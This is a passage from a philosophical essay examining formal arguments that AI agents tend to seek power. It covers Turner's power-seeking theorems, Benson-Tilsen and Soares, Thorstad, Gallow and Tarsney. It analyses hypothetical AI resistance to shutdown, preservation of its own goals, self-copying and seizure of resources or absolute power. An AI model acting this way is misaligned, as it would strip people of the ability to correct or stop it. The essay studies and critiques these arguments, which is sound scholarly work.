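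### Useful without adaptationism

Potochnik's defence of the models is the best one because it doesn't depend on how often they succeed. In what she calls the weak use, a sound model is still informative when the animals don't match it, because the difference is a clue to another factor, such as a recent change in the environment or a genetic constraint.

Potochnik's example is Orzack's 1986 study of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. The optimality model predicted how a female's proportion of sons should depend on the size of an earlier female's brood in the same host. The data varied widely and fitted the prediction poorly. Orzack proposed that the second female detects a chemical signal left by the first, responds to it imprecisely, and may miss it if the first brood is small. Potochnik notes that this explanation still needed testing, but the failed model had directed attention to the patterns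 that needed explaining.

She stops short of advising biologists to look for adaptations first, because she thinks the other influences deserve study in their own right. Her defence is convincing for existing traits, but a forecaster still needs to know beforehand where these models tend to work.

### When optimality models predict well

The feeding studies and the wasps together suggest six conditions:

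1. The measure is close to fitness. Hamilton's formula counts grandchildren, while the diet model counts energy and leaves out predators.
2. The modeller knows the real options and their costs. A mother wasp either fertilizes an egg or doesn't, but a hunter's options include chases that researchers may forget to time.
3. The animal can get the information it needs. Wasps adjust their sex ratios more closely to the size of a host that has stopped growing.
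4. Selection has had time to shape the response in similar conditions. A choice between two delayed rewards in a laboratory may be unlike anything the animal's ancestors faced.
5. Mistakes are costly. Both the wasps and the great tits are least exact where an error makes little difference.
6. The prediction doesn't depend on the details of one model. Stephens observes that any model in which animals maximize their rate of gain predicts longer stays after longer journeys, while the all-or-nothing diet depends on assumptions that are easy to upset.

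Of these conditions, the instrumental convergence argument comes closest to meeting the sixth. If power helps with most goals, a forecaster can be wrong about an agent's goal and still be right that power would help the agent achieve it. But a prediction that doesn't depend on the agent's exact goal can still fail because the agent has other options, lacks information, or follows a rule that worked in training. For example, a robot with no information about its off switch won't protect the switch, whatever the robot's goal.

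## The agent that can be shut down: the theorems on power-seeking

Turner complained that nobody in the coffee robot debate had asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) took up that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many simple environments, including many where an agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. The proof doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. Whether we can use it to predict how real machines will behave depends largely on what "most" means.

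### A robot with four possible endings

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, as Russell did for the coffee robot. In these models, the present state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Russell used a single reward function that counted only coffee, whereas Turner and colleagues vary the reward function and keep the rest of the model fixed.

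Suppose a robot can either shut itself down permanently or roll into a hallway. The hallway has three doors, to a kitchen, a library and a garage, and each door locks behind the robot. It can't stay in the hallway, so it will spend the rest of time either shut down or in one of the three rooms.

Because the process never ends, the rewards could add up to infinity, so theorists usually discount later rewards. They multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, hardly anything beyond the next state matters. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient, until only its average reward over the long run counts. A perfectly patient robot ignores the hallway's reward, because it passes through the hallway once and stays in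 a room forever.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues start from a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent in state $s$ can expect if its reward function is $R$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions, which describes what someone believes about the agent's goal. Then

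$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the reward functions in $\mathcal{D}$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front turns a total into something like an average per step, so the result stays finite for a very patient agent. POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense, measures how well an agent could do, averaged over the goals it might have, without reference to anyone else.

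To calculate the robot's POWER, we draw the value of every state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutting down, the robot gets the same draw forever, which averages 1/2. In the hallway, it can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. So the hallway has more POWER, whatever the discount rate.

The best policies don't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3. For a patient agent, the second action is still the best one under two-thirds of its possible goals, because the more powerful state would be a detour.

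### What "most reward functions" means

An agent's options in a state are the futures it could bring about from there. Turner and colleagues represent each future by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. One state "contains a copy" of another state's options if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in the second state into an option in the first.

Once the robot has shut down, it can only stay shut down forever. If we swap the names "shut down" and "kitchen", this option becomes staying in the kitchen forever, which the robot in the hallway can do in the long run. So the robot in the hallway has a copy of the shut-down robot's one long-run option, plus two others.

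Turner and colleagues define "most" by permuting a reward function, which means reassigning the same numbers among the states. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.9, the kitchen 0.7, the library 0.4 and the garage 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings. A patient robot does best to shut down in the six where shutdown gets the 0.9, and to keep going in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the permutations. When they write that most reward functions favor going on, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor going on as favor shutdown. They apply the same test to probability distributions by permuting which states get which chances of a high reward.

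Their theorem about keeping options open holds at every discount rate. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent has no other way to reach the states involved. Then the first action wins or ties the vote on both POWER and the probability of being optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that environments rarely have the exact match this requires. Even the robot's choice doesn't fit, because the robot spends a step in the hallway before it reaches a room, while shutdown begins at once.

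Their theorem about patient agents avoids the problem because it concerns only where an agent ends up. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set. So there is no single lasting state that most reward functions favor over all the others together.

That is true of both the kitchen and shutdown, but a robot can leave the kitchen, whereas in these models it can never leave the shutdown state. A patient agent whose best outcome is anything other than shutdown must therefore avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If moving left means that a ghost kills the player at once, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes within reach, most reward functions make it best not to go left, though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

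The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown the best ending with one that makes going on better. The partner is made by swapping the values of shutdown and the kitchen, which gives the kitchen the highest value. Repeating the swap restores the original, so no two reward functions share a partner. Going on is therefore best under at least as many reward functions as shutdown is. In the example above, the six permutations in which shutdown has the highest value pair with the six in which the kitchen does. Going on is also best in the remaining 12, where the library or the garage has the highest value.

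This argument guarantees only that shutdown is optimal for no more than half of the reward functions. It doesn't guarantee the three-to-one margin in favor of continuing that we see here. Turner and colleagues suspect that power-seeking is optimal for larger majorities in more complex environments, but they did not prove it.

### When shutdown has a head start

If we draw the values of all four endings independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, each ending is equally likely to have the highest value. So in 25% of cases, a patient robot does best by shutting down.

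Now suppose that the developers want a robot that is willing to switch off, and that they partly succeed. They can't set the value of shutdown exactly, but it always falls somewhere between 0.8 and 1, while the rooms still get anything from 0 to 1. If shutdown is worth $x$, all three rooms are worth less with probability $x^3$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\int_{0.8}^{1}x^3\,dx=\frac{1-0.8^4}{0.8}\approx 0.74.$$

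So shutdown is now the best choice in about 74% of cases. The theorem still holds, because it also counts the three permutations in which a room gets the high value instead:

| Which ending gets a value from 0.8 to 1 | Shutdown is best | POWER after shutting down | POWER in the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 74% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One of the rooms (three permutations) | 9% | 0.50 | 0.91 |

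Three of the four permutations favor going on, and the average over all four is still 25%. But these developers have the permutation in the first row, not one chosen at random.

To make a forecast from the theorem, we have to add the symmetry assumption, that a goal is as likely as any other goal made by swapping which outcomes get which values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier in practice than others. They also write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find it hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking.

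Oddly, the robot has more POWER after it shuts down than in the hallway, given the beliefs about its goal in the first row of the table. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the distribution in this way, which is why they count votes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a related doubt about prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

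A head start for shutdown also matters less as the number of alternatives grows. If the hallway had 99 rooms with independent values, shutdown would be best in only about 5% of cases, even if its value were between 0.8 and 1. Someone who rejects exact symmetry can therefore still expect most agents to avoid shutdown, if they think the real world offers an agent very many independent outcomes. To prevent this, the developers would have to place shutdown's value very near the top or make the values of the alternatives depend on one another.

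### Undirected variation and undirected goals

The symmetry assumption resembles biologists' assumption that variation is undirected, although nobody seems to have compared the two. Gould thought that selection could be the sole creative force in evolution only if variation had no direction of its own. If it has none, a biologist who knows what selection favors can mostly ignore where the variants came from. Likewise, if goals have no direction of their own, a forecaster can ignore where they came from and predict what most agents will do from the structure of the environment alone.

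Biologists have better grounds for their assumption. Some kinds of mutation are more common than others, but a mutation does not become more likely because it would be useful. Developers, however, choose what to reward based on the behavior they expect to get. Selection can also work against a bias in mutation for thousands of generations. Nothing in Turner and colleagues' model corrects a bias in the supply of goals, so the bias directly affects the forecast, as it did when 25% became 74%.

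But developers may well bias goals against shutdown. They usually build a robot to do some job, and a robot that switches itself off at the first opportunity is useless. If they meant it to work in the kitchen and gave the kitchen a value between 0.8 and 1, shutdown would be best in only 9% of cases. Giving up the symmetry assumption therefore doesn't remove the danger, but it does mean that a forecaster has to find out which way developers and their training methods bias an agent's goals, and by how much.

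### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the theorems concern agents that avoid being switched off, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about agents that would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that agents would try.

He adds that POWER is harmless in itself, because an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may be preparing to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

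Turner and colleagues grant much of this. They only conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Even so, resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem. If a system has both the ability and a reason to stop its developers from switching it off and correcting it, a fairly small mistake in its goal may become permanent. An agent that prevents its own shutdown has also already taken some control away from people. This justifies a good deal of safety research, but it is much less than Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a system might resist by quietly copying itself somewhere else and then leave everyone alone.

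The hallway model is also simpler than the situation that worries people, because the robot decides for itself whether to shut down. A modeler can add a person who might press the switch, as Russell did with the coffee robot. But the model then treats the person as part of the environment, who acts with fixed probabilities and doesn't have goals or respond to the robot's plans. The theorems leave out the details that determine whether the robot keeps more options open by overpowering people, bargaining with them or avoiding them.

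An older model yields a more alarming conclusion from stronger assumptions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into separate regions. The agent assigns each region a value based on that region's state and picks the plan with the highest final total. Resources let the agent do things it otherwise couldn't. In an optimality model, this means they enlarge the feasible set, so the best available option can't get worse.

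Suppose people live in one region and the agent can take resources from it without using up any of its own in the end. Let $u$ be the best total the agent could achieve elsewhere without those resources, and $u'$ a total it could achieve with them. Let $\Delta$ be the greatest difference that the state of the human region can make to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if

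$$u'-u>\Delta.$$

If the agent is indifferent to the region, $\Delta$ is zero and any gain elsewhere is enough. The condition resembles Russell's rule for when the coffee robot should press its button.

They illustrate the result with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, then spend that energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent gives no weight to the region where humans live and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys all the bits there except possibly one. If it gives that region some weight, it still turns nearly every bit there into a 1 or destroys it, which is also bad for people who liked the region as it was.

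Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems show that an agent would disempower people, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must maximize a single sum, know the outcome of every plan, be able to take the resources without lasting loss, and not care enough about what people want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

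Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. He replies that designers could simply give the human region a large weight, after which the agent would prefer to move resources into it. This answers the case of indifference, but an agent that cares enormously about the human region might still fill it with 1s. The designers would also have to give the agent the right concerns about that region, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

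### Dreamland

In his cleverest objection, Thorstad applies the theorems to a different environment, replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available everywhere else, so by the same theorems, most reward functions favor going there.

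The hallway robot shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that after shutting down, the robot can spend eternity imagining any one of nine sheep, and that we draw a separate value for each. Nine of the 12 possible endings are now harmless shutdowns, so shutting down is best in 75% of cases. It was best in only 25% when shutdown was a single ending, although nothing outside the robot's head has changed.

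Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state, because an agent might treat shutdown like a large network.

The second reply is clearly better, and Turner had already done some of the work it requires. He considered agents whose rewards depend only on certain features of a state. In one example, an agent on a small grid cares only about the shape it is standing on. It can go left to reach a triangle, or right to reach a circle or a star. Here we should count shapes rather than squares, and two thirds of the ways to assign values to the three shapes favor going right. Similarly, if an agent cares only about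 the outside world, all nine sheep have the same features and count as one outcome, so shutdown is again best in 25% of cases.

Dreamland therefore shows that the count depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, though it doesn't refute every counting argument. The theorems can't determine whether nine sheep count as nine outcomes or one. Similarly, Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists had counted the chin as a separate trait before asking whether it developed as one.

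Much can depend on this choice. Turner also found that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears if an agent's goals can be about its entire history, including its own actions. Suppose an agent chooses whether to shut down and then presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. In the formal model, it keeps pressing buttons after shutdown, although they no longer do anything. There are 1,024 possible sequences of presses whether or not it shuts down, so a goal about such sequences is as likely to favor shutdown as survival.

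If the agent's goal depends only on what it observes, and each sequence of actions leads a surviving agent to different observations, there are 1,024 possible histories after survival and one after shutdown. If the values of these histories are independent, shutdown is best in about one case in a thousand.

Most people would say that goals about pressing buttons in a particular order are silly, and that a useful machine will care about things like coffee or factories. That premise is reasonable, but it is about what agents want, and anyone who adds it hardly needs to count states. An agent that cares about what happens in the world has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't affect the world afterward. This is close to Russell's original argument.

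### From permuted goals to an actual agent

Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about permuted goals. He imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in one room, and 1 to each of two states in another. This agent shuts down because it values shutdown most. It would do something else if we swapped some of these values, but it acts on the values it has.

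The argument therefore has to be that the agent could easily have had the other values. Thorstad tests this on himself, valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who mildly approves of robbery and is horrified by helping. It isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out like that. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favor crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

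This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a probability directly from the number of permutations, because neither an upbringing nor a training method assigns values to outcomes at random. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that models that assume nothing about designers show at most that designers need to use some judgment.

Still, his example makes the problem look easier than it is. Robbing an old lady is obviously wrong, and nearly everything in a decent upbringing teaches that, but it isn't obvious whether shutting down is better or worse than finishing a job. If we swap the values of "shut down when asked" and "finish the work first", we get a robot that seems merely conscientious. Developers could plausibly produce that robot by accident, since they reward finishing work far more often than they reward stopping. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn that eliminating itself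 would be better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but the agent could learn this and still resist shutdown in the many cases where far less is at stake.

Turner had already tried to answer this kind of objection without assuming that all permutations are equally likely. If a short computer program calculates a reward function that favors shutdown, a slightly longer program can calculate the same function and then swap two of its values. So power-seeking goals can't all be much more complicated than safe ones, and training that favors simple goals wouldn't necessarily produce safe ones.

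Turner used this to derive a weak lower bound on the probability of power-seeking goals. If each extra bit of program length halves a goal's probability and the swap takes 20 bits, the bound guarantees only that power-seeking goals are at least about a millionth as likely as safe ones. Turner thought the true figure was probably far higher, because many different swaps would work and some power-seeking goals are already simple. Both points are plausible, but neither yields an estimate. The argument does show that a preference for simple goals isn't enough to rule out dangerous ones.

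### Turner's second thoughts

The theorems in the 2021 paper are about optimal policies, and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, told Turner that it was a mistake to think about those at all. Ngo gave the example that if evolution had found the best possible arrangement of neurons for a human's reproductive success, we would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information. We can't learn how people actually behave by studying that ideal. He argued that in an environment as complicated as the real world, the optimal policy for an AI system is just as unattainable.

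A critic of adaptationism could have made the same point. Ngo's perfect human brain is the best option only because he has put no limits on the feasible set. Without such limits, teleportation would likewise be the best way for an animal to move.

Turner at first defended the theorems as a useful simplification, like a physicist's assumption that a cow is a sphere. He also argued that even if we don't know a very capable agent's best policy, we can sometimes predict what it won't do. We can be confident that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves without knowing how he will open the chess game. Similarly, if people can see that an agent with a certain goal would do better by staying on, a more intelligent agent should be able to see it too.

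This is probably the best argument for applying the theorems to imperfect agents, because avoiding an obvious mistake takes much less ability than finding the best possible policy. But the argument applies only to an agent that, like Kasparov trying to win at chess, already has the goal in question and chooses its actions by working out how to achieve it.

Turner later decided that Ngo had been right, and that his own refusal to listen had made his work much less useful. He also came to see it as a serious mistake to treat a reward function as a description of an agent's goal, since the rewards developers give during training shape a system without necessarily becoming its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, had already extended the results to many agents that are not optimal, but a proof about such agents doesn't show which goals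 training will give them.

He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that uses its own internal utility function to compare plans. He rejects the claim, which he has heard from others who worry about AI, that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and not about AI systems' psychology. The world determines which plans would work and what each would require, but an agent that hates lying and an agent that hates people will choose different plans from the same options.

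## An agent with unknown desires: what decision theory alone predicts

Suppose that an AI system does choose among plans by working out which one best serves its goals. How much can we predict about its choices if we don't know those goals? The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have both tried to answer this with decision theory, which studies what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and desires. They don't limit the agent's desires to rewards collected as it moves from state to state, as Turner and colleagues' theorems do.

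### Sia's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi, put the Nike symbol on the moon, or do something too strange to describe in English.

Like Thorstad, Gallow doesn't infer that Sia would pursue resources just because they would be useful. He adds that trying to get them takes time and may fail. Some people have told him that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia's drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. He is only half right, because whether Sia minds spending time depends on its desires, but how long the attempt takes and how likely it is to fail depend on its abilities.

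Gallow represents Sia's desires with a function $D$, which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, or "world" for short. He makes three assumptions about our beliefs. We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well on average. A value above this average is as probable as one equally far below it. And learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility,

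$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that Sia gives to world $W$ if it does $A$.

It follows that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, whatever the acts are. For any desires that make Sia prefer seizing a power station to leaving it alone, we can reflect every value around the average, so that Sia dislikes each thing as much as it used to like it. The reflected desires are just as probable, and they reverse the preference. So if Sia makes a single choice between two acts, knowing that one of them brings resources doesn't help us predict the choice.

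Gallow does find three biases once Sia has more than two options or will make further choices later.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one world is as good or as bad as that world, while an act that might lead to many worlds has the average of their values, which is rarely extreme. Suppose the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, and Sia must choose between one act with a certain result and two that each depend on a coin toss. Sia has a 37% chance of choosing the certain act and a 32% chance of choosing each of the others. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst of the three.

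Sia is also biased toward choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, a different prize is available each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, Sia has a 90% chance of turning down the first one.

Finally, Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose $a$. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third world, $a$ with changed desires. If the values of the three worlds are independent and come from the same distribution, the best world is one in which Sia keeps its desires in two-thirds of cases. But Sia should sometimes change its desires. For example, if it wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, and pressing the right-hand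 one would give it a lasting obsession with pressing the left, it should press the right-hand button.

### Why the biases fall short of seeking power

Gallow doesn't think these biases make human extinction the default result of building Sia. An attack on humanity might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents often create decisions for one to make. And even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it may be very unlikely to do either. Similarly, people asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

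Gallow also argues that a bias toward more choices isn't a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. He finds that Sia will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin that way. The example works only because the safe option leads to no further choices. Staying alive usually keeps choices open, so in most real situations this bias would favor survival.

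When Gallow posted a draft in 2023, a commenter objected that none of his examples included an action, such as acquiring technology or resources, that puts an agent in a better position to get what it wants later. Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply in such cases. More plans begin by seeking power, which makes Sia more likely to seek it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

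Depending on the case, Sia may be more likely to choose the option with more later choices or the one that leaves less to chance. Suppose Sia can take a guaranteed prize now or go on to choose among three gambles, each with four equally likely prizes. If the values Sia assigns to the prizes are normally distributed, it goes on in about 65% of cases, compared with 75% if the three later options were guaranteed prizes. Making the gambles more uncertain can't bring this below 50%, because Sia has only a 50% chance of preferring the guaranteed prize to any given gamble. Now suppose Sia can choose between two guaranteed prizes if it stays, and each later gamble is spread over a vast number of prizes. All the gambles will then have nearly average value, so Sia will go on only if both guaranteed prizes are worse than average, and will stay in about 75% of cases.

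The commenter still has the stronger argument about resources. People want money and technology largely because they make results easier to control. If Sia can acquire them fairly reliably, it will have more options later, and those options will leave less to chance. Both biases therefore favor acquiring them.

Gallow has said that objections should target how he spreads probability over Sia's desires. The weakest part of his method is the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Gallow counts two worlds as different if Sia reached the same result by different routes, and allows Sia to love one and hate the other. He has a good reason, since an agent that wants to calculate pi may not want to take time off to fight humanity. But a robot that wants coffee will probably be about equally satisfied whichever door it uses to fetch the coffee. If the values of all such pairs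 are unrelated, Sia cares as much about how it acts as about what it achieves. Turner had already found that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears when goals can be about an agent's own actions.

### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney does not assume independence. His agents move through a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, until they reach one of finitely many outcomes. A complete plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

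A random agent, in Tarsney's sense, maximizes expected utility, and we know only three things about the probability distribution that its utility function comes from. Swapping values between outcomes doesn't change how probable a utility function is, which is the symmetry assumption again. No range of utility functions has zero probability. And the agent is almost certain to care which outcome it gets. Tarsney then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two paths, one of which ranks higher on some measure:

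- Weak convergence: a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked path as the other.
- Strict convergence: it is more likely to take the higher-ranked path.
- Absolute convergence: it takes the higher-ranked path with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that fits the three conditions.

The simplest way for one path to give more power is to offer every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. Suppose a robot must choose between two hallways. One leads to a kitchen and a library, and the other leads to the same two rooms and a garage. If the robot likes the garage best, it takes the longer hallway. Otherwise its favorite room is on both, and it chooses a hallway at random. If no two rooms tie, each is the favorite in a third of cases, so the robot takes the longer hallway with probability

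$$\frac13+\frac12\cdot\frac23=\frac23.$$

Tarsney proves that a path with strictly more lotteries is always more likely in this way. The convergence is strict but not absolute, because an agent that doesn't want the additional options has no reason to prefer them.

An agent is almost certain to choose a path that expands its options in every direction. Suppose one hallway leads to each of the three rooms with probability 1/3. In a second hallway, the robot can shift a probability of 0.1 from any room to any other. Unless it has no preference among the rooms, it will take the second hallway, because it can shift probability from its least favorite room to its favorite. It will even accept some danger to do so. If the rooms are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the first hallway is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the robot would still choose the second if the added risk of ending up in the worst room were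 less than one in six.

Tarsney argues that several of Bostrom's convergent values fit this pattern. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it had died by doing nothing. An agent that learns something can ignore it. Money or energy may help an agent achieve almost anything. He admits that these comparisons are idealized, because nearly every real choice closes off some options while opening others.

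Gallow's way of counting worlds weakens the prediction even in the simple case. If the robot cares which hallway it uses as well as which room it reaches, there are five outcomes instead of three. With independent values from the same distribution, it takes the longer hallway in 60% of cases instead of 67%. Expanding its options in every direction no longer makes the choice almost certain, because the robot might dislike the hallway itself. Tarsney concedes a similar point about agents with a strong enough aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction to power. But developers may be able to train one rather than the other, in which case the suggestion no longer applies.

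One path rarely contains everything that another offers, so Tarsney also compares paths after relabeling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. This extends the results, but an agent is no longer guaranteed to be more likely to choose a path with a larger set of lotteries. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of the kitchen, 1/3 of the library and 1/6 of the garage. The other path offers two lotteries over the same rooms, in the same order, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the kitchen and the library, the second path contains a copy of the first and has an additional lottery. But the robot takes the first path whenever it prefers the kitchen to the library and the second whenever it prefers the library, so each path is equally likely. The additional lottery only raises the chance of the library for a robot that would have taken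 the second path anyway. Tarsney proves that a path is more likely if its options extend beyond the relabeled copy in every direction.

### Options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that no score for how much power a situation gives can guarantee that, between any two situations, a random agent would usually choose the higher-scoring one.

Suppose a robot faces four possible endings. On one path, it can rule out any one ending, and each of the other three then has a 1/3 chance. On the other path, it can raise the chance of any one ending to 1/2, and each of the others then has a 1/6 chance. The better path depends on how easy the robot is to please:

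| What the robot values | Ruling out one ending | Raising one ending to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three endings are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One ending is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that is content with all but one ending wants to avoid that one, while a robot that is content with only one ending wants the best chance of getting it. If we know nothing about which endings a robot prefers, it could be either kind. If we assign nearly all the probability to one kind, we can predict the robot's choice almost with certainty, but assigning it to the other kind reverses the prediction.

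For values in between, write $u_1\le u_2\le u_3\le u_4$. The robot prefers to rule out its worst ending when

$$\frac{u_2+u_3+u_4}{3}>\frac{u_1+u_2+u_3+3u_4}{6},$$

which simplifies to $u_2+u_3>u_1+u_4$. In other words, it does so when the two middle endings are together worth more than the best and the worst. Under Gallow's assumptions each path is equally likely, because reflecting the values around their average reverses the inequality.

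Tarsney considers one natural way to score power, which is to find the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of endings and average these probabilities. In this example, both paths score 31/48. That seems a fair measure of how much power they give, but it is useless for predicting what either robot would do.

This resembles the case of the juncos, which preferred a fixed or a variable reward depending on how well fed they were, though neither literature seems to have made the comparison. A biologist had to know how much food would satisfy a bird before predicting its choice. The instrumental convergence argument avoids this problem only when most goals favor the same option. Tarsney's result shows that for some choices they don't, and that a forecaster then needs to know something about how the agent came to have its goals.

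### Absolute power and other people

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a chance at absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is worth more than absolute power to an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goal, because the agent can use it to bring about its favorite outcome. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good.

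How hard an agent would try depends on what it has to lose. Score its best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0, and suppose that an attempt to seize absolute power succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise leads to its worst outcome. If its present prospects are worth $v$, it makes the attempt when

$$s>v.$$

An agent whose prospects are worth 0.3 will try to seize power if it has better than a 30% chance of success, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs better than a 95% chance. The calculation leaves out any dislike of seizing power, but it shows why two agents with the same abilities might behave very differently.

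Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may be a good guide if some future systems are capable enough to have a real chance at near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative if AI agents instead live among many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. This conclusion comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but only for agents that start with a great advantage.

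One agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power limits another's only when they want different toppings and won't give way. The cases that worry people are different, because people would probably not give way to an AI system that wanted to use their farmland for solar panels. But that conflict depends on what the agent and the people want and how they respond to each other, which Tarsney's propositions don't specify.

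### Promoting a goal

Bostrom defines a convergent value as one whose attainment would increase the chances of achieving the agent's goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments of this type need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers two philosophical views, one based on probability and one on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

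An action can make success more probable than one alternative would and less probable than another would, so it isn't enough to say that the action makes success "more probable". For example, seizing a city's computers might make a chess program more likely to win than doing nothing would, but less likely than studying the position would, because people would try to stop the program.

Gallow and Tarsney largely avoid this difficulty by comparing the expected utilities of an agent's options, including their costs and risks. Their results therefore depend on the premise that a capable agent maximizes expected utility.

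### The expected utility premise

Omohundro accepted the premise because agents that don't fit it can lose resources without gaining anything, like his traveler who drives in circles. The title of Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* sums up the idea. Bales rejects the simple form of the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Tarsney is also skeptical of the argument, although he uses the premise.

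The mathematics behind the argument shows that an agent whose preferences obey four rules acts as if it maximizes expected utility. It must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must not go in circles. If it prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both must not change that preference. The last rule, continuity, requires it to accept a small enough risk of something bad to get something better.

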